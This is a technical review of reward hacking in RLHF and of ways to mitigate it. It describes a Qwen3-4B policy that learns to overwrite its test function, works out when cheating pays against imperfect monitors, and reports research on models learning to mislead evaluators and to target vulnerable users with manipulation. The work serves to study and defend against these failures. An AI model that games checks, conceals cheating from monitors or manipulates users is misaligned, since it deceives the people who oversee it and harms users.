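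These ensembles used the mean score. In the list example, only three of the five members produced the same surge when used alone, so a more cautious rule than the mean might have helped. It would have been less useful against hacks that every member rewarded. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that differences between members' scores can signal doubt about answers near the line between preferred and rejected, but the scores often differ too little on answers far from the training data. For example, all the members may score longer answers slightly higher, and continue to do so for very long answers.

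### Doubt within a single reward model

Newer methods look for unreliable scores without training several reward models. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compress each answer into a short internal representation before scoring it. Let X stand for the compared answers, S for their representations and Y for the labeller's choice. Their method, InfoRM, trains the reward model to maximise

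$$I(S; Y) - \eta\, I(X; S \mid Y)$$

I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term grows as the representation gets better at predicting the labeller's choice. The second penalizes other details of the answers that the representation retains, and η sets the weight of this penalty. The aim is to discard features that happened to accompany preferred answers but do not help to predict preferences.

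Miao and colleagues noticed that answers which GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking usually had unusual representations. They therefore added a penalty for the distance of a representation s from those of the policy before reinforcement learning:

$$R = r - \gamma\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

The earlier policy's representations have mean μ and covariance Σ, and γ sets the penalty's strength. A shift counts for more in directions where ordinary answers vary little. For example, a shift of 2 units counts as 2 if the standard deviation in that direction is 1, and as 20 if it is 0.1.

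The researchers tested the method on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as judge. Without the distance penalty, InfoRM won 36% to 58% of comparisons with the lowest-score ensemble and lost 10% to 24%, with the rest tied. It did not always beat an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. On prompts testing harmlessness, the Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with InfoRM alone won 29.7% of those comparisons and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty added, it won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

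GPT-4 both identified the hacks and judged the results, so the tests could miss faults that GPT-4 overlooks. If labellers favour confident answers, the method's compression may keep information about confidence, because that information helps predict their choices. Like a KL penalty, the distance penalty can't remove a hack that was already common before reinforcement learning.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) focuses on the direction of each update. The training algorithm samples a group of answers to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage, A. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, so an error that reverses the sign makes a worse-than-average answer more probable or a better-than-average answer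 less probable.

A typical reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, h, and its final layer takes a weighted sum of them. Ono and colleagues calculate how far those weights would have to move before the advantage changed sign. With h̄ for the group's average list, this distance is

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h \rVert}$$

The method, SignCert-PO, then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.25 and an answer's list lies 2 units from the average. With an advantage of 1, Δ is 0.5 and the answer keeps half its weight. With an advantage of 0.2, Δ is 0.1 and the multiplier is −1.5, so the update makes the answer less likely instead of more likely. The method resets ε for each batch so that a chosen share of answers, 40% in one set of runs, gets a negative multiplier.

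The table gives win rates against human-written reference answers, as judged by a gold model. The ensemble column shows results for the variance penalty with three smaller reward models.

| Task and policy | Before | Ordinary training | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
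| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training did badly, and it took almost no extra time. A rival method that changes how the reward model is trained did better on summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, reaching 78.3%. The ensemble may have done poorly partly because its members were smaller, although larger ones did not help the Pythia 1B policy. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and quality collapsed when Ono and colleagues cut the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001.

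The researchers chose every method's settings by its win rate as measured with the gold model, which a developer training on real preferences would not have. The test for doubt also uses only one reward model, so if that model gives a hack a large and stable lead, the sign of the hack's advantage looks reliable and the hack keeps most of its weight.

### Length

Length is an easier target because a program can count words. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, describe verbosity as the most common form of reward hacking in practice, and attribute it largely to labellers' preference for longer answers. The simplest remedy subtracts a fixed charge for each token, the word or word fragment that a language model writes at each step:

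$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \alpha L(y)$$

L(y) is the number of tokens in answer y, and α is the penalty per token. The right value of α depends on how strongly reward correlates with length, which changes as the policy's answers change. A fixed α can therefore be too low at one stage of training and too high at another.

ODIN instead changes the reward model, giving it two output layers, called heads, on a shared model. Together, the heads learn to predict labellers' preferences. Training also encourages the length head's score to correlate with answer length and discourages that correlation in the quality head's score. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

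The judge may also favour long answers, so a single win rate would be a poor test. Chen and colleagues instead trained many policies with different settings and compared the best evaluation score each method reached at each answer length. A stronger KL penalty prevented excessive length but also lowered the scores. The length penalty per token gave better results at a given length, and ODIN did better still, with two reinforcement learning algorithms. ODIN also needed less tuning than the methods it beat.

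Removing all correlation between score and length can introduce errors. If fuller answers are better on some set of prompts, true quality correlates with length there, and a score with no such correlation must be wrong about some answers. Length can also be the wrong thing to penalize. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, a reward for factual consistency made summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers, and a length penalty would have strengthened that effect.

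Correcting for length does not remove the other ways to raise a reward. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a length correction in their experiments with methods such as direct preference optimisation, and it did not prevent overoptimisation.

### Flagged cheating

A developer can also penalise answers that a monitor identifies as cheating. An open-source benchmark tests this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The function run_tests() checks each solution, but a loophole lets the model's code replace that function. The prompt names the function but does not reveal the loophole.

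Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. Within 80 to 100 training steps it had learned to replace the function, and after 200 steps it cheated on about 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway.

The benchmark experiments compared two ways of handling a flagged answer. A penalty deducts 3 points, the same amount that a correct solution earns. Screening leaves the answer out of the update, so the answer has no direct effect on the policy. The researchers repeated each combination of monitor and method three times.

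With a perfect monitor, which ran the real tests, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Some cheating remained under screening because correct solutions that also replaced the function stayed in the update and earned full reward, so replacing it became more common.

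The researchers then flipped some of the perfect monitor's verdicts to make it 90% or 70% accurate. The penalty still reduced cheating more than screening did, but it also harmed learning more. With the 90% monitor, cheating took hold in one of the three penalised runs, and the average cheating rate across all three was 15%.

The rewards explain that run. An honest failure earned 0.5 points for correct formatting, and an undetected cheat earned 3.5. A detected cheat fell back to 0.5. If the monitor catches nine cheats in ten, cheating earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, so it pays better than failing honestly. Leaving false alarms aside, a penalty c makes cheating the worse choice only if

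$$p\,c > 3$$

where p is the share of cheats that the monitor catches. At 90%, the penalty must exceed 3.33 points. A penalty of 4 would bring the average for cheating down to −0.1, but it would also punish honest answers more severely whenever the monitor flagged them by mistake.

Another monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Its accuracy during training was about 80%, yet with the penalty, cheating stayed at 0% in all three runs. With screening, the model learned to cheat in one run. The probe did better than the randomly corrupted monitor, which was 90% accurate, so the outcome depends on which answers a monitor gets wrong as well as on its overall accuracy.

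The last monitor used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as a judge. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of cheats but raised so many false alarms that its accuracy during training was only about 50%. The penalty still gave some protection, but cheating took hold in two of the three screened runs. With either the penalty or screening, the policies learned to program much less well than they did with the probe or the perfect monitor.

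Across all the monitors, the final cheating rate was above 20% in four screened runs and one penalised run. At equal monitor accuracy, coding performance was about 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with a penalty. A penalty therefore seems the better choice when the monitor catches most cheats and raises few false alarms, while screening does less damage to learning when false alarms are common. The comparison is rough because each combination had three runs, and most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a rate of 40% to 60%. Penalising the cheating a monitor can see can also teach a policy to conceal it.

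All of these monitors depended on information about what to look for. The perfect monitor had the real tests, the researchers trained the probe on examples of cheating, and the judge's instructions listed common ways to cheat. A length penalty likewise addresses only length, and an ensemble needs at least one member that does not share the error. A short, persuasive wrong answer can escape all three penalties if labellers routinely accept answers like it. Reward models trained on their judgements will all score it highly, and a monitor will not flag it without some way to detect the error.

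## Does training on fallible labellers teach a model to mislead them?

Penalties leave labellers' own mistakes in the reward. The usual proposal for removing those mistakes is to hire labellers who make fewer of them, which assumes that what labellers get wrong becomes a habit of the policy. The argument has four premises:

1. Labellers make systematic mistakes. Some feature other than quality, such as confidence, makes them more likely to approve an answer.
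2. The training reward favours the same feature.
3. Training makes the feature more common in the policy's answers, including its wrong ones.
4. The feature also works on people who judge the trained policy, so they accept more of its wrong answers.

Together, these imply that RLHF makes a model's errors harder to catch. Most researchers accept that this can happen but disagree about whether it does in ordinary training, where a policy can also earn reward by being right.

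### Labellers who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found an early case in text summaries. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers from the data company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries, and the largest runs used 60,000 of these choices. The trained models mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news.

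Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written reference summaries in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained policies' summaries by 55% to 45% and 60% to 40%.

Copying has an advantage, since a sentence taken from an article usually stays true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 and 29 of those from the copying policies were accurate. Policies that had first learned to imitate the reference summaries copied much less, but only 11 and 20 of their summaries were accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying.

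But accuracy does not explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied sentences to the reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers were judging something different from what the researchers meant by quality. Checking for copied text is easy, so labellers who relied on this check could work quickly, and the researchers did not notice the problem in time.

The researchers also refitted the reward model 19 times during training, using new comparisons that included the current policy's summaries. Refitting may reduce a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, but it could not remove the bias towards copying, because the labellers who made the new comparisons used the same shortcut.

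The 96% figure came from the same pool of labellers who had supplied the training comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues call such an evaluation "perilous". It shows that the policy has learned to satisfy the labellers, but not that their judgements capture what the developer cares about, and training rewards the policy for exploiting any quirk in how they work. The models ranked differently on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. The copying policies scored 11.2 for Reddit and 28.7 for news, while models that had only imitated reference summaries scored 11.9 and 31.1. ROUGE is a crude measure and favours imitation, but it does not depend on the labellers' shortcut.

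The 2019 work is good evidence that a policy can learn a labeller's habit, but it isn't evidence that the policy learned to mislead, because most of the copied summaries were accurate. Rewarding agreement with the reader is more worrying, since agreement can conflict with the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of human comparisons released by Anthropic. Labellers were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training against reward models sometimes increased agreement while reducing truthfulness.

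### Testing the answers on people

Wen and colleagues measured whether people accept more wrong answers from a model after RLHF. One task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

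Each policy had 7 billion parameters and trained on one of three rewards. For the reading questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and their supporting arguments. A general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the third reward was for passing the two easiest APPS tests. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59. The correlation between one evaluator's verdicts and another's was 0.63, and the correlation between evaluators' verdicts and true correctness was 0.49.

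The researchers then asked 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers. They had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training.

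| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from a change in which questions it got wrong. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

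Wen and colleagues found that error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the result. The rise was statistically weakest in programming, which had ten evaluators (p = 0.049). Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the result either.

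Training changed the kinds of errors the policies made. Before training, the reading policy sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, or invented evidence unrelated to its answer. Afterwards its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was relevant, including made-up economic statistics that one evaluator found convincing. The trained programming policy wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

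In a control experiment, the researchers used the same algorithm but rewarded policies for true correctness. Correctness rose, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that the policies learned to be persuasive because of the flawed rewards rather than because of reinforcement learning in general.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe like the one described in the previous section. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write bad code when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the method had detected that code almost perfectly. It did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

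### Missing stories and cut prompts

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, dispute Wen and colleagues' description of their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. The three had planned to build on the work and began by rerunning its code. Their critique appeared in December 2025 and then in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiments show how strong that incentive is in normal practice.

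Their main finding is that both reward models scored answers to the reading questions using only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without the story. The reward models could therefore check whether an argument sounded plausible, but not whether it was true. A table in the original paper's appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. A reader therefore could not have known that only the policy received any of the story.

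The policy itself saw only part of each story, because the training code cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question.

That puts a low ceiling on what training could achieve. A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would have an expected accuracy of

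$$0.12 + 0.88 \times 0.5 = 0.56$$

or 57% with the lower estimate of 86%. The ceiling is approximate, because some wrong options may look implausible even without the story. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original policy in the general setting started at about 52%, so even a perfect reward could have raised its accuracy by only a few points. In their reruns of the original code, the trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, which is a sensible way to guess when only the argument affects the reward.

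Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the general reward model the full story. They replaced the original language model, Llama 2, with Llama 3.1, which could process such long texts. They also asked the policy to reason before choosing an answer instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the proxy reward rose too, although the training curves in their appendix show accuracy rising from 36% to 70%. In the original set-up, the reward had risen while accuracy fell slightly.

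Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and prompts without the full story, again giving the policy shortened stories and the reward model none. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. But accuracy no longer fell during training, so they say reward hacking had already disappeared. This follows from their definition, which requires true quality to fall. Under the broader definition used earlier for RLHF, it is still reward hacking when the proxy reward rises while accuracy stays near chance.

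### How much the critique overturns

The rerun covers one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the task-specific reward model, which also lacked the story, or separate the effects of the new model and the new prompts. They cite limited computing resources, since each run with full stories needed eight large processors for about three days.

They also had no human evaluators, so although their result contradicts the finding that training leaves correctness unchanged, it does not show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. A model could give fewer wrong answers while those that remain become more convincing. Suppose that acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original general setting, while wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total. The share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted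 would fall from 24% to 20%, even though people would be worse at catching any particular error.

Chandna and colleagues reply that a model can hack people only if it hacks the reward model, and that they saw no reward-model hacking once they had fixed the set-up. But if a reward model gives higher scores for both correctness and persuasiveness, rising accuracy can hide an increase in the persuasiveness of wrong answers, just as it can hide padding.

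The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the programming prompts and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why evaluators found the programs hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they say in the LessWrong forum version of their critique that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Most prompts were intact, and passing the two easiest tests did depend on what the program did. However, no labeller supplied this reward. The experiment shows what happens when a policy trains on a check as shallow as a hurried evaluator's. Applying it to labellers assumes that a reward model trained on such evaluators would behave similarly.

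Wen and colleagues answered the criticisms in a statement that Chandna and colleagues published with the LessWrong version. They say they chose the flawed rewards deliberately, to imitate flawed supervision, but never prompted, trained or directly rewarded the policies to deceive people. They say that withholding the story simulated labellers who have no time to check a long article. They defend the shortened inputs by saying that popular training software commonly cuts texts and that many companies cannot afford to do otherwise, even if the leading laboratories can. Wen also told the critics that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

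The comparison with hurried labellers is only partly convincing. The team's own evaluators had the passage and three minutes, and before training 57% to 59% of their verdicts were right, compared with 50% for guessing. Their verdicts therefore carried some information about correctness, while a reward model without the story has almost none. The defence of shortened inputs is weaker because a policy that cannot find the answer cannot choose to be right rather than persuasive, even though cutting texts may be common.

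The corrected set-up may err in the opposite direction. A reward model with the full story and markings for verified quotations resembles a patient, well-equipped labeller more than a hurried one. A much better test of what fallible labellers teach would give the policy the full story and train it on the verdicts of people who had the passage but too little time to read it properly, which neither experiment did.

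Real labellers can also lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* studies RLHF in which the people giving feedback observe only part of what happened, and proves that deception is one of two ways it can fail. Collecting more comparisons would not solve this, because the problem remains even if the developer knows exactly how people would rate everything they can observe. People labelling a long document or a lengthy piece of automated work may also see only part of what matters. A reward model without the story is a more realistic stand-in for them than for people labelling short answers that anyone can check.

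### Training on users' approval

Some developers also train on feedback from the people who use a model, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested this kind of training with simulated users in settings meant to resemble practical use. The policies reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the policies learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately.

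A model can learn to manipulate users even if only a few are vulnerable. Suppose a manipulative answer raises approval from 50% to 90% among the vulnerable 2% but lowers it from 50% to 20% among everyone else. Manipulating every user would lower average approval to about 21%, while manipulating only the vulnerable ones would raise it to 50.8%. The developer would hardly notice that small rise, but training can reinforce the manipulation of vulnerable users because it increases their approval by 40 percentage points. A check of 100 random conversations would include only two vulnerable users on average.

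Paid labellers are harder to exploit in this way than users are. The policy usually trains against one reward model fitted to many labellers' choices, so it cannot adapt an answer to the weaknesses of the particular person judging it. Labellers also mostly read conversations in which they have no personal stake, whereas users may ask about their own plans or beliefs and enjoy hearing that they are right. Users often ask because they do not know the answer, and they may rate the response long before they could discover a mistake.

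Developers also have more control over labellers than over users. Ziegler and colleagues gave their labellers written instructions and about 100 worked examples, and sent 5% of the questions to five people to measure agreement. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a trial, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially if they agreed blindly with the model. Users go through no such screening. But screening and instructions have limits. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 study, the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of Reddit comparisons but with the labellers on only 46%, where chance would give 25%.

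The boundary between the two groups is blurred. Chatbot Arena's judgements come from anonymous, untrained users, who often spend about a minute on each. These judgements supplied the data for the general reward model in the reading experiment. Some of the difference therefore depends on how developers collect and use ratings, as well as on who gives them.

Experience with deployed models is suggestive but less controlled. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* recounts that OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable. The rollback alone does not show which part of the training caused the flattery. Chandna and colleagues say that production systems have learned to mislead people, and attribute this to training on user feedback. Carroll worked on both the critique and the experiments with simulated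 users, so his objection to the reading experiment does not come from doubting the general danger.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern in one model, where satisfaction and misleading language both rose after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language measured became more common, including unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. These findings don't show how many people believed something false as a result.

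### Which premises hold

There is strong evidence that labellers make systematic mistakes, and the copied summaries show that a reward fitted to labellers can lead a policy to rely mainly on their shortcut. Wen and colleagues' study gives direct evidence that persuasive habits learned from an automatic reward also work on people. The critique doesn't undermine this finding, because the evaluators had the passage and still accepted more of the wrong answers.

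No one has yet proven that ordinary training on paid labellers' judgements makes wrong answers more convincing when the policy has the information it needs and the labellers can partly check its work. The reading experiment did not meet those conditions, the programming experiment replaced labellers with two easy tests, and the corrected rerun did not measure whether people were fooled.

A policy that can learn to be right still has an incentive to mislead. In the opening example, replacing a plain wrong answer with a correct one gains 70 points of approval, but replacing a confident wrong answer gains only 30. Persuasiveness can therefore weaken the reward for learning the truth. If the reward model has no access to the evidence, that reward is close to zero, however expert its labellers were. Hiring better labellers will help only if both they and the reward model have the information needed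 to check an answer.

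## What expertise, time and assistance add to a labeller's judgement

A labeller protects against reward hacking only if they can check whether an answer is correct. The best measure of that ability is their false-positive rate on answers written to persuade, which is the share of wrong answers they approve. A labeller could score zero by rejecting everything, so a good labeller must also approve most correct answers.

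In the opening example, sounding confident raised a wrong answer's approval from 20% to 60%, and making it correct too added only 30 points, for 90% approval. If experts approve wrong answers 20% of the time, however confident the answers sound, making a confident answer correct raises its approval by 70 points.

Experts can help without reaching that standard. Suppose that on prompts the model can't solve, a fifth of its answers start out confident and the rest plain. Suppose also that the reward is the chance of approval and the KL penalty has a strength β of 0.1. If confident answers are 40 percentage points more likely to be approved, their odds at the optimum are multiplied by e⁴, or about 55, so 93% of the answers end up confident. If experts cut that advantage to 10 points, the odds grow by a factor of only 2.7, and 40% end up confident.

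An average false-positive rate can hide a weakness. If experts approve 20% of wrong answers through random lapses, the policy has no pattern to learn. Suppose instead that a fifth of the wrong answers cite an obscure theorem, and the experts approve all of those and none of the others. The average is still 20%, but training would favour citing the theorem until experts approved nearly every wrong answer. Training can raise the false-positive rate, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments, so developers need to measure it on answers from a policy already trained against similar judgements.

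### Agreement and care

Developers often measure easier things, such as how often labellers agree. After Ziegler and colleagues found that their labellers were rewarding copied text, Stiennon and colleagues supervised a new group much more closely. They gave labellers paid training, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities the labellers might otherwise have missed.

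On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the labellers matched a researcher's choices about as well as another researcher did. This suggests that the labellers had learned the researchers' standard, but it is weak evidence that their choices were correct. Two people who are each right 84% of the time and make unrelated mistakes agree on about 73% of two-way choices, whereas two who always pick the more confident answer agree every time, even if they are right only 60% of the time.

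A majority vote removes many individual slips but keeps any mistake that most labellers share. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Removing the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how Anthropic chose labellers in 2022 mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and not for agreement. Anthropic banned a few who supplied very poor data, but otherwise hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. That may work when labellers make different mistakes, but if they share a tendency to overrate confident answers, the reward model will learn it.

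Careful work is also different from the ability to check. Companies test for care by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a contract that pays a bonus to labellers who do well enough on such questions. If labellers never changed their behaviour, adding questions would quickly make the result almost certain. But a labeller who expects to pass comfortably can save effort by working only just hard enough. Under the best contract that still induces the desired effort, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to

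$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

where n is the number of hidden questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a factor of only about 4.5.

These questions need nearly certain answers, so that a wrong choice shows a lack of effort rather than a difference of opinion. They should also look like ordinary questions. In an experiment with 90 people, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared realistic hidden questions with obvious ones, such as an instruction to select the first option, and found that the realistic ones separated accurate labellers from inaccurate ones more clearly.

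However, they chose the realistic questions from comparisons on which a reward model was most certain. Such questions are unlikely to test whether a labeller can spot an error that the reward model also misses. To test that, a developer could hide persuasive wrong answers with known errors among the comparisons.

### What careful labellers miss

Even attentive labellers can overlook factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited crowdworkers (people who do short tasks online) for *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, accepting only native English speakers with perfect approval records. One group checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Another group rated the overall quality of the same texts.

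Hosking and colleagues tested crowdworkers' attention by sometimes including an answer to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated it below the proper answer more than 97% of the time. But factual errors lowered the overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did. Crowdworkers also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although they had instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that labellers first form a general impression, which then influences how they judge each kind of error.

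The researchers next told language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

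So confidence can make a labeller less likely to notice an error, as in the opening example. The size of the effect is less certain because the comparison depends on the researchers' own annotations, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased. The texts covered everyday subjects, so the researchers' advantage probably came more from careful checking than from specialist knowledge.

Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness raised the ratings or whether good answers seemed more assertive. They offer preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models sound more assertive: a Llama 2 model trained on a lot of human preference data sounded more assertive than other models with equal quality ratings. But the models also differed in other ways.

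### Experienced programmers with time to check

Specialists with plenty of time also miss errors. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and asked other contractors to review it. The reviewers came from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes per review and could run the code, consult manuals or decline the task.

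CriticGPT, a model trained by RLHF to write critiques of answers, caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. So did ChatGPT when prompted to write critiques. The choice of bugs did not obviously favour the models, because the researchers asked contractors to insert bugs that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts, though they did not strictly enforce this requirement.

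McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the reviewers' poor results. Most importantly, the reviewers made too few comments despite the time they spent. They also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some bugs were hard to find. Extra time therefore helps only if the labeller uses it to look for more problems, and years of experience must cover the relevant subject to be useful. Reviewers declined 4% of tasks, usually because the text was not in English or the task was broken, so they seem to have rarely declined for lack of knowledge.

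Help from CriticGPT made reviewers' critiques more comprehensive. But critiques that list more problems are also more likely to include trivial complaints and invented bugs. Reviewers working alone invented far fewer bugs than the models did. With CriticGPT's help, reviewers caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer than it did.

If a critic invents a bug, a labeller can be led to reject a correct answer. Suppose a critic lowers approval of confident wrong answers from 60% to 30%, but also lowers approval of correct answers from 90% to 80%. The gap in approval between correct and confident wrong answers would still grow from 30 to 50 percentage points, so the critic would be useful despite its mistakes. But if it invented bugs mainly in unusual code, the policy could learn to avoid unusual code even when it was correct. McAleese and colleagues do not know which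 balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones is best for training, because finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each balance tested.

They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second labellers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have trusted incorrect critiques.

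### Evidence, verdicts and practice

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which kinds of assistance labellers can use without trusting them too much. They asked people to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models was accurate. The labellers had been screened for general competence, not fact-checking skill, and could search the web.

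The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches for evidence, quotes it and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times and takes the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of usable attempts that agree with that verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the human labellers' majority verdict instead.

| Who gave the verdict | All 1,918 sentences | 280 low-confidence sentences |
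|---|---|---|
| Individual labellers | 75.1% | |
| Majority of labellers | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences sent to unaided labellers | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with low-confidence sentences sent to labellers shown evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Labellers were less accurate than the AI, but they improved the overall result because they did better on the sentences that were hardest for it. The 62% threshold may make the method look slightly better than it is, since Jain and colleagues chose it from those that worked best on the same sentences.

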